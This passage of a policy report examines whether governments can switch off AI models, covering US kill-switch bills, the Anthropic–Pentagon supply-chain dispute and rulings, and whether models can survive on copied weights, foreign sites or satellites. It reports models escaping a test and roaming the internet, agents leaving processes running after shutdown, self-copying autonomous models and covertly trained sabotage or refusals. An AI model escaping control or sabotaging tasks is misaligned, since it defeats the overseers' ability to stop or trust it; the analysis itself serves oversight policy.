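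The draft has a bigger gap in dealing with a defiant company. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, so a developer could keep its most powerful model for internal use and probably stay outside the law. The triggers also mostly concern systems that misbehave. If a model did exactly what its owners wanted while helping them overthrow the government, there would be no loss of control. The trigger for interfering with a shutdown instruction might apply, but some other law would first have to make the instruction lawful.

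The fines wouldn't deter a company that expected to win. The maximum for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, about half of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, and the secretary could impose it only after a hearing. A less conspicuous but more important clause would let the attorney general sue in a federal district court if a company violated the law or was about to. That would give the government the legal claim it now lacks, and a judge could then issue an injunction that marshals would enforce at the data centre.

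### Other proposals and their critics

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would make AI companies build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models (Anadolu Agency, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, 2026). On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Paul argued that hasty action on a technology Congress didn't understand could kill innovation.

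Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block a release earlier than it could use a kill switch, before customers depended on the model, but this wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally.

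California has taken only a preliminary step. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which required officials to recommend changes to state law by November 16. One possible change was to require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works. The order didn't give anyone the power to use such a switch. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A state requirement could be useful nationally because so many developers have their headquarters in California, but a federal law that overrode state AI rules could cancel it.

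By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so supporters would have to introduce it again.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object in Lawfare that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House draft does name the official in charge, and Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that this gives the decision to the Trump administration. The draft is much less clear about when a shutdown is justified, because almost any serious software fault could count as pursuing an unintended goal. The secretary would therefore have wide discretion over systems that millions of people depend on. The only limit on the order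 itself is that it must be proportionate to the incident.

A narrower trigger would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also give a company more to argue about while its models kept running. The draft sensibly keeps the order in force during an appeal. This protects the public if the secretary is right, though a mistaken order would interrupt service for days or weeks.

### Britain and China

British ministers already have broader emergency powers than American officials. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. The regulations can ban activities and take property, with or without compensation. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them, but the government can make new ones.

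The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cyber-security regulation and add a more specific power, letting a minister direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. These powers would be useful against a data centre in Britain, but most of the machines American developers use are elsewhere.

Chinese officials face far fewer legal obstacles. Regulators can suspend an AI service that breaks the rules, and the central government can approve restrictions on network traffic across a region. The state also owns the main grid companies and telecoms carriers. In July 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, four days after its shares began trading in New York. Didi accepted the decision and promised to make changes. A Chinese company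 can sue some government agencies, but a judge is very unlikely to block an order that the Communist Party's leaders want enforced.

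## What developers physically control once a model is deployed

An order to switch off a model works only if the company that receives it can switch the model off. A developer can usually do so while the model runs on the developer's own service. Once a customer has a copy on machines the customer controls, the developer may be unable to stop it, change it or find out how people use it.

Customers' copies of a model weaken the chokepoint argument because they keep running when a government closes the developer's data centres. They also strengthen it, because a developer can't switch off copies it can't reach, so a government with its own copy has less to fear from a dispute with the developer.

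The best evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department first argued that Anthropic might switch off its model, Claude, during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so, and the government's lawyers eventually stopped relying on that argument.

### Four abilities and six arrangements

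Physical control over a deployed model consists of four separate abilities:

- stopping a running copy;
- changing it, either by altering the weights, instructions and filters or by replacing the whole model;
- seeing how people use it;
- preventing anyone else from running it.

Someone can have one of these four without the others. A cloud operator can stop a tenant's model by unplugging the servers, even if encryption keeps the operator from reading the model's conversations. A contract provides none of them. It lets the developer sue a customer who breaks the terms, which may deter the customer but can't shut down the machine.

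The table shows who has each ability in the six usual arrangements.

| Where the copy runs | Stop it | Change it | See its use | Keep others from running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Machines the developer rents | Developer or cloud operator | Developer | Developer | Developer, if the operator protects the file |
| A cloud provider's own sales platform | Cloud provider, at the developer's request or on its own decision | Developer makes new versions; cloud provider installs them | Mainly the cloud provider | Developer and cloud provider together |
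| Customer's machines, under a private licence | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer; the developer can only sue |
| Classified government network | Government and its contractors | Developer makes new versions; government decides whether to install them | Government and its contractors | Government and its contractors |
| Anyone's machines, from open weights | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Nobody |

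A developer that rents machines can shut down a model running on them, but so can the cloud operator, by suspending the developer's account. The developer also has to trust the operator with the weights, because the operator's staff can physically reach the machines that hold them. Encryption makes the weights harder to copy, but the developer can't inspect every server in the operator's data centers.

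A developer that sells its model through a cloud provider's platform controls less of the operation. Customers send their requests to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose software runs the model and bills them for it. To withdraw the model, the developer has to ask the provider to stop serving it. The provider will normally agree, since it wants to keep selling the developer's models, but the provider's staff carry out the shutdown.

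Under a private licence, the customer has the model file. The developer can add software that starts the model only with permission from a licence server. A customer with the complete weights can usually bypass that check by running the model with different software. The check is much harder to bypass if the weights stay encrypted except inside secure hardware, and a developer might require this for its best models.

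Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control. The developer can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but nobody can recall the copies other people have saved. Those copies would keep working even if a government closed the company.

### Switching off a model on the developer's own service

A request to a model on the developer's own service passes through several programs. One checks the user's account, another chooses a machine that has the weights loaded, and others may filter the request or the answer. The developer can intervene at any of these points by closing an account, stopping offering the model, or ending the processes that hold the weights in the chips' memory.

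A model working as an agent may have started programs on other computers that can keep running after the model stops, or obtained passwords to other companies' systems. When shutting down the model, the developer therefore also has to find those programs and revoke the agent's credentials.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a leading developer can remove a model from public use within hours. But the copies that staff use for research and testing can keep running, and those may be more capable than any model on sale.

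Stopping a model also requires someone to notice that it needs stopping. According to Ted Lieu's office, the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in 2026 roamed the internet for four days. If they were still running on machines that OpenAI controlled, the company could have stopped them at any time, and the delay came from detecting the problem or deciding what to do. A shutdown procedure therefore has to specify who watches the model, who can order a shutdown at any hour, and which commands to run.

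### What Anthropic could do with the Pentagon's copies

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

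According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and Claude Gov has weaker forms of two of them.

Training is the first layer, and it applies to both versions. Anthropic trains its models to follow human intentions and values, and the effects of that training are in the weights the customer receives.

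Commercial Claude also has monitoring software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring only gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block a request or alter the model's behaviour.

The last layer is a usage policy, which customers accept by contract. The Pentagon's version allowed some activities that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

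Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. It can't "access, alter, or shut down" the copy afterwards, and it can't read the prompts. The copy is static, meaning its weights don't change with use. To change the model's training, Anthropic has to make a new version that replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

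Most of these details come from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. They are still good evidence, because the Pentagon operates the systems and could have contradicted him but didn't. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on March 17, 2026 that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that real-time access to deployed models was not its "true concern".

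In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work. A static copy on a classified network can also refuse prompts, but Anthropic can't access that copy to correct it.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

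The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic was concerned about surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that existing law wasn't written to cover, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

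On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The conflict then became public and escalated quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |
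| March 3–4 | Hegseth signs formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic receives notice the next day |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| March 26 | The California judge temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| August 27 | Anthropic wins in California |
| September 25 | The Pentagon wins in Washington |
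| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and made two threats. He might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, by arguing that the company was essential to national security.

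Trump announced the ban in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help. Hegseth then barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised an order that broad.

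The formal designations were narrower, but the combined effect on Anthropic was severe, even though the government took no physical action against data centres. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

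Yet some officials still wanted to work with Anthropic. On March 4, the day Anthropic learned of the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's new cyber-capable model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. Replacing Claude would also not be easy for the Pentagon.

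### The Pentagon's case

Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military by insisting on limits stricter than the law.

The memorandum drew partly on the negotiations. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that this was the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that media accounts named the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.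 Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The fear that a developer could veto military uses of its model has some basis even if the developer has no off switch. A contractor that has promised to follow Anthropic's policy may stop a project when its lawyers see a possible breach, even though the software would keep working. If an officer has to call a supplier for permission during an operation and is willing to abide by the answer, the supplier has a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could avoid the problem by buying from another supplier.

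The stronger argument from the government's lawyers is that Anthropic could secretly train a model to follow the company's own moral and policy views before handing it over. Anthropic would not need a connection to the classified network to do this. The model might then refuse certain targeting requests or deliberately answer them poorly, and the cause would be somewhere among billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary program code.

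Testing can reduce this risk but not remove it. Suppose officials try 10,000 realistic prompts and find no sabotage. The usual statistical rule for a test with no failures is to divide three by the number of trials, so they can be 95% confident that sabotage occurs in fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. At a million prompts a day, that could still mean up to about 300 sabotaged responses daily. The estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. If the model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain country or weapon, and no test prompt mentions it, the tests will miss the behaviour.

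Michael also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. That can't happen to a static copy, though a new version might be worse than the old one at some tasks. The Pentagon can refuse a new version, but then it has to keep using a model that rivals may have overtaken.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions but didn't tell the court that it had found any. Anthropic stood out because it had openly refused to support two uses, which gave the Pentagon some reason to expect similar limits in the model's training. But a supplier planning sabotage would have done better to accept the contract without objecting.

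### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under one of them. The laws have similar purposes but define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, first enacted in the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
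| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product to deny its function |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Free speech | The government punished protected speech | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it in advance | Notice afterwards was enough |
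| Result | Designation set aside | Designation remains |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about contract terms. She added that many defence technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, so the Pentagon's reasoning would apply to most of them.

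Lin also concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael had produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and his friendly email of March 4 was hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The law requires the Pentagon to explain to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, and it had not done so. Its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

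Her judgment covered the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude. Anthropic had accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors. After the ruling, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that observers expected the government to appeal.

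In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority interpreted the 2018 law to cover anyone who manipulates a product's design or operation so that it stops performing a function. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

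The majority responded to Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges were especially worried about a model failing during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the same worry came up at the hearing in May, when Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao described it as "a fundamental black box".

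Katsas and Rao also let Hegseth make a "clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. They considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic later received and answered the Pentagon's evidence without changing Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law doesn't apply to a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

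The two judgments are partly compatible, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed on the constitutional questions, even though they considered many of the same events. Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a buyer rejecting a supplier that wouldn't agree to an essential term.

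Henderson's warning identifies a real problem with the majority's approach. Every AI developer influences its models through training, and nearly all train them to refuse some requests. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation whenever an official wants the refused service, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI supplier on the same ground. The majority is factually right about new versions, but the same risk exists when buying AI from any company.

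Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its petition for a rehearing. It argues that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supports a rehearing, as do other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

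The full court had not announced a decision by mid-November, when Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's judgment protects its business with other agencies.

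### Influence before delivery

Neither court found that Anthropic could interfere with a copy of Claude already on a classified network. The courts disagreed about how much Anthropic's influence on the next copy should matter. A developer decides what a model learns, which requests it refuses and when a new version is ready. After delivery, the customer decides whether to install the model, what to use it for and when to switch it off.

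The developer's influence works slowly. If Anthropic had refused to supply new versions in February 2026, the Pentagon's existing copies would have kept working but gradually become less useful as other models improved and opponents learned the copies' weaknesses. The Pentagon would have had months to find a replacement, whereas a remote off switch would have given it no time. It had set itself about six months to remove Claude anyway.

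A customer with the weights, suitable chips and permission to alter the model can sometimes undo the developer's choices. A modest number of examples is often enough to train out an obvious refusal. But the customer has to know what to remove, so a behaviour that never appears in testing would probably survive, as would any hidden loyalty to the developer trained into the model.

A model's influence can also outlast its use, through the things it makes. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the California court the section 3252 designation would not have prevented a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system. The Pentagon could have banned this separately. Engineers can read and test such software more easily than they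 can inspect a model's weights, but a hidden flaw in it would remain after the contractor stopped using Claude.

A government in conflict with a developer could close every site the developer uses without immediately losing the copies of the developer's model on its own classified networks, as long as those copies run on separate machines. But it would lose new versions and the help of the people who built the model.

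A law that requires developers to keep a kill switch would not work on those copies, because the developer has no connection to them. If officials found that a version was dangerous, they would have to contact every organisation that held the file and rely on each one to stop using it. They would need a list of those organisations, and it would not include anyone who had been given a copy without permission.

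## Whether a model can carry on somewhere else

Closing every known site that runs a developer's model stops a great deal of computing but may not eliminate the model. The weights are a file, so the developer can place copies in other buildings or countries before a conflict begins, and customers who hold their own copies can keep running them. The chokepoint argument's fourth premise, that a model stopped in one place does not carry on elsewhere, is therefore often false if taken literally. However, the developer will find it much harder to replace the hundreds of thousands of chips that made the model profitable and powerful.

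### Copying a model and finding chips for it

The weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer them in a little over 13 minutes.

To run the model, the developer has to fit the weights into its chips' memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The weights barely fit, leaving 128 gigabytes for everything else the model needs while running, including the text it is processing. Two servers, or 16 chips, are more realistic. Together they draw about 20 kW, roughly as much as 17 average American homes.

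Suppose a developer has a million chips, slightly fewer than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and keeps 1% of them after a shutdown. It would have 10,000 left, enough to run 625 copies of the model. The table extends this calculation to other cases. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each copy can work on 50 tasks at once and that training a successor takes 100,000 chips three months. They don't account for the difficulty of getting very large groups of chips to work together efficiently.

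| Chips left | Share kept | Copies | Tasks at once | Time to train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 62,500 | 3.1 million | 9 days |
| 100,000 | 10% | 6,250 | 310,000 | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 1% | 625 | 31,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 62 | 3,100 | 25 years |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 1 | 50 | about 1,600 years |

Losing 99% of the chips cuts the total work a model can do by 99%, but each remaining copy is as capable as before on most single tasks. The exceptions are problems that a model can solve only by running for a very long time or by trying many approaches at once.

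### What the lost capacity was for

A developer's revenue depends on how much work its models do for customers. With 1% of its chips, it could serve about 1% of its former demand, and many customers would avoid a company that the government was trying to close. Research would suffer too, because engineers test new ideas by training many smaller models, which uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. The developer could also no longer run millions of AI agents at once to write software or influence an election.

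Other uses need very little computing. A few copies of the model could advise the company's leaders, look for flaws in a particular program or help plan a legal defence. Even 31,000 simultaneous tasks is a lot of work by the standards of most organisations. A shutdown that leaves 1% of the chips running would ruin a business that sells AI to the public, but it might not stop a small group with a narrow, harmful aim.

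Better training methods could make the remaining chips more useful. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, if the developer waited a year before starting, 10,000 chips would train the successor in ten months instead of two and a half years. At the higher rate, they would take about two weeks. But competitors would benefit from many of the same improvements and would have far more chips, so the developer would still fall behind.

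Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can do AI research, because they could find better methods quickly without a large training run. A few copies might be enough to produce many ideas. Testing those ideas would still take chips, and it's unclear how much that would slow the models down.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

*The Closing Window* examines whether the major governments could still prevent further AI development if they decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

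The paper considers an agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and gather all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research that could make the limit useless, such as work on distributed training. People could keep using existing models. Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to carry out such an agreement, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

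| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Distributed training; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | | |
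| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Five pathways have the worst rating. Two concern better ways of training models, which researchers can't unlearn. The other three concern dangerous models, which people can copy. Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

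A model that could operate by itself might obtain its own computing and copy itself to new servers. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude or attempting to shut down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough. A company's copies are easier to track down because they depend on employees whom officials can question and arrest.

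The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the case for them is stronger for models than for chips. Barnett writes that the wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but the paper's table rates it only as difficult to reverse. The table's rating seems right, because chips wear out and only a few factories can replace them. Model weights can last as long as someone keeps copying the file.

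Barnett also says that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Cutting the power erases a model from the chips' working memory but leaves its file on the site's storage drives. To eliminate the model, a government would have to get every copy deleted. Barnett argues that even if it succeeded, it could not prove this to other states.

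Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". One reason is that ordinary training creates many copies of a model, because developers load the weights onto large numbers of chips and save the model repeatedly as it improves. Even complete, tamper-proof records of training wouldn't rule out a copy someone made outside that process, and a developer has better access to its own machines than any outsider. Inspectors who confirm that a particular drive is blank still can't rule out a copy on another drive.

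If a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, Barnett recommends at least monitoring what its developer runs and watching for weights leaving the company. This may fail if a copy left before the monitoring began.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people in many countries may download them, and nobody has a complete list of who they are. A court can order a website to remove the file, which slows new downloads but doesn't delete existing copies. If only a limited group has received the weights, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, though this would be extremely difficult to confirm.

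Barnett and colleagues list technical measures that would help, including models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. They give both measures their lowest readiness rating.

A developer facing a shutdown could threaten to publish its best model. Publishing it would keep the model in use somewhere, but would also give it to competitors and the government. A company that wanted money or power would be giving away its main advantage, so the threat is more credible from people who care mostly about the model's survival.

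### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is an example of a state cutting off electricity to computing. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to guess repeatedly at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and they earn bitcoins when they guess correctly. The network's hashrate is its total guessing speed, measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

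China had about 44% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in May 2021. The government then cracked down on mining, and on June 18 officials in Sichuan, a province with cheap hydropower, ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the worldwide hashrate fell sharply after the ban, to 57 exahashes per second on June 27. But by December 21 it had reached 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.

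Miners had moved abroad. The American share of the hashrate rose from 22% in June 2021 to 38% in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18% by August 2021, but then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners there to suspend work. The government also raised their taxes and cracked down on unregistered operations, and the country's share fell to 13%.

China's own figures are harder to interpret. Its reported share was zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22% in September and was still 21% in January. Many miners had probably carried on and disguised their location until they felt safer, since they could hardly have built that many secret sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance got its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the earnings, and the pools it had data from held only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate. Its project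 lead said it wasn't clear how many Chinese miners had unplugged their machines that summer, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Those who stayed often used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid.

The ban stopped a lot of computing within weeks, but the worldwide total recovered within about six months. A substantial minority of miners apparently never left China. AI developers differ from miners in ways that affect whether they could do the same.

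Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and exchange little data, so their owners can put a few in almost any building with cheap power. Large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast connections and heavy cooling, so they are much harder to hide. Running a few copies of a finished model is more like mining.

Miners also owned their machines and could ship them abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and a cloud provider wouldn't ship its chips overseas to help a tenant defy the government. A developer could send only the weights, but it would then need to rent chips in its new location, and most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, the country it would be leaving. Many of China's miners had moved to the United States, a large country with power to spare.

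### Foreign data centres and small sites at home

Roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing is outside the United States, and 10,000 chips would be a tiny part of it. Moving abroad could help a developer escape one government, especially if the host is that government's rival, but the developer would then be under the host's control. The host could cut its power or send in police, and it could change its mind quickly, as Kazakhstan did with the cryptocurrency miners who moved there. It could also demand a copy of the weights in return for protection, knowing that the company had few other places to go.

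The US government would keep some influence over a developer abroad. American cloud companies could suspend its accounts in other countries, and sanctions might deter foreign ones from serving it. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could work against a small number of uncooperative states. Such pressure or threats might not be enough if those states had a lot of untracked hardware, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

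At home, the government's main problem would be finding the machines. The 625 copies in the earlier example would draw about 12.5 MW, 1% of the IT power at Colossus 2, and could be spread across several buildings. Police could enter any site once they had its address and a warrant. But Barnett warns that monitoring every cluster capable of running a dangerous model might be prohibitively difficult, and considers it far cheaper to prevent such models from being trained.

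Governments could make the search easier by starting early. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and letting them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres periodically. They also list protected channels for whistleblowers, which would be especially useful against a company, since its staff would know where the remaining copies were.

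Small sites could contribute to training as well as inference if distributed training improves. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or have internet providers look for unusual data traffic, though a competent adversary might avoid detection.

### Computing in orbit

A satellite gets its electricity from sunlight, so no utility can disconnect it, and police can't enter it. But in late 2026, very little AI computing is in orbit.

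The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025, the first data-centre-grade graphics chip in orbit, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*. The satellite operator Kepler put 40 small Nvidia processors into service on ten satellites in March 2026, according to Sacra's *Kepler and Axiom Normalize Orbital Procurement*. China has launched 12 computing satellites and run one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*.

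On October 1, Google launched a prototype satellite carrying four of its own AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, the company had received the satellite's first AI response, described as a "Hello World" milestone (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). This work is experimental. It would take 13 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold a one-terabyte model.

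In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to the FCC's notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The commission approved the plan on November 25. TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026) reports that SpaceX has told investors it could begin launching in 2028. The licence requires only one working satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites on December 1.

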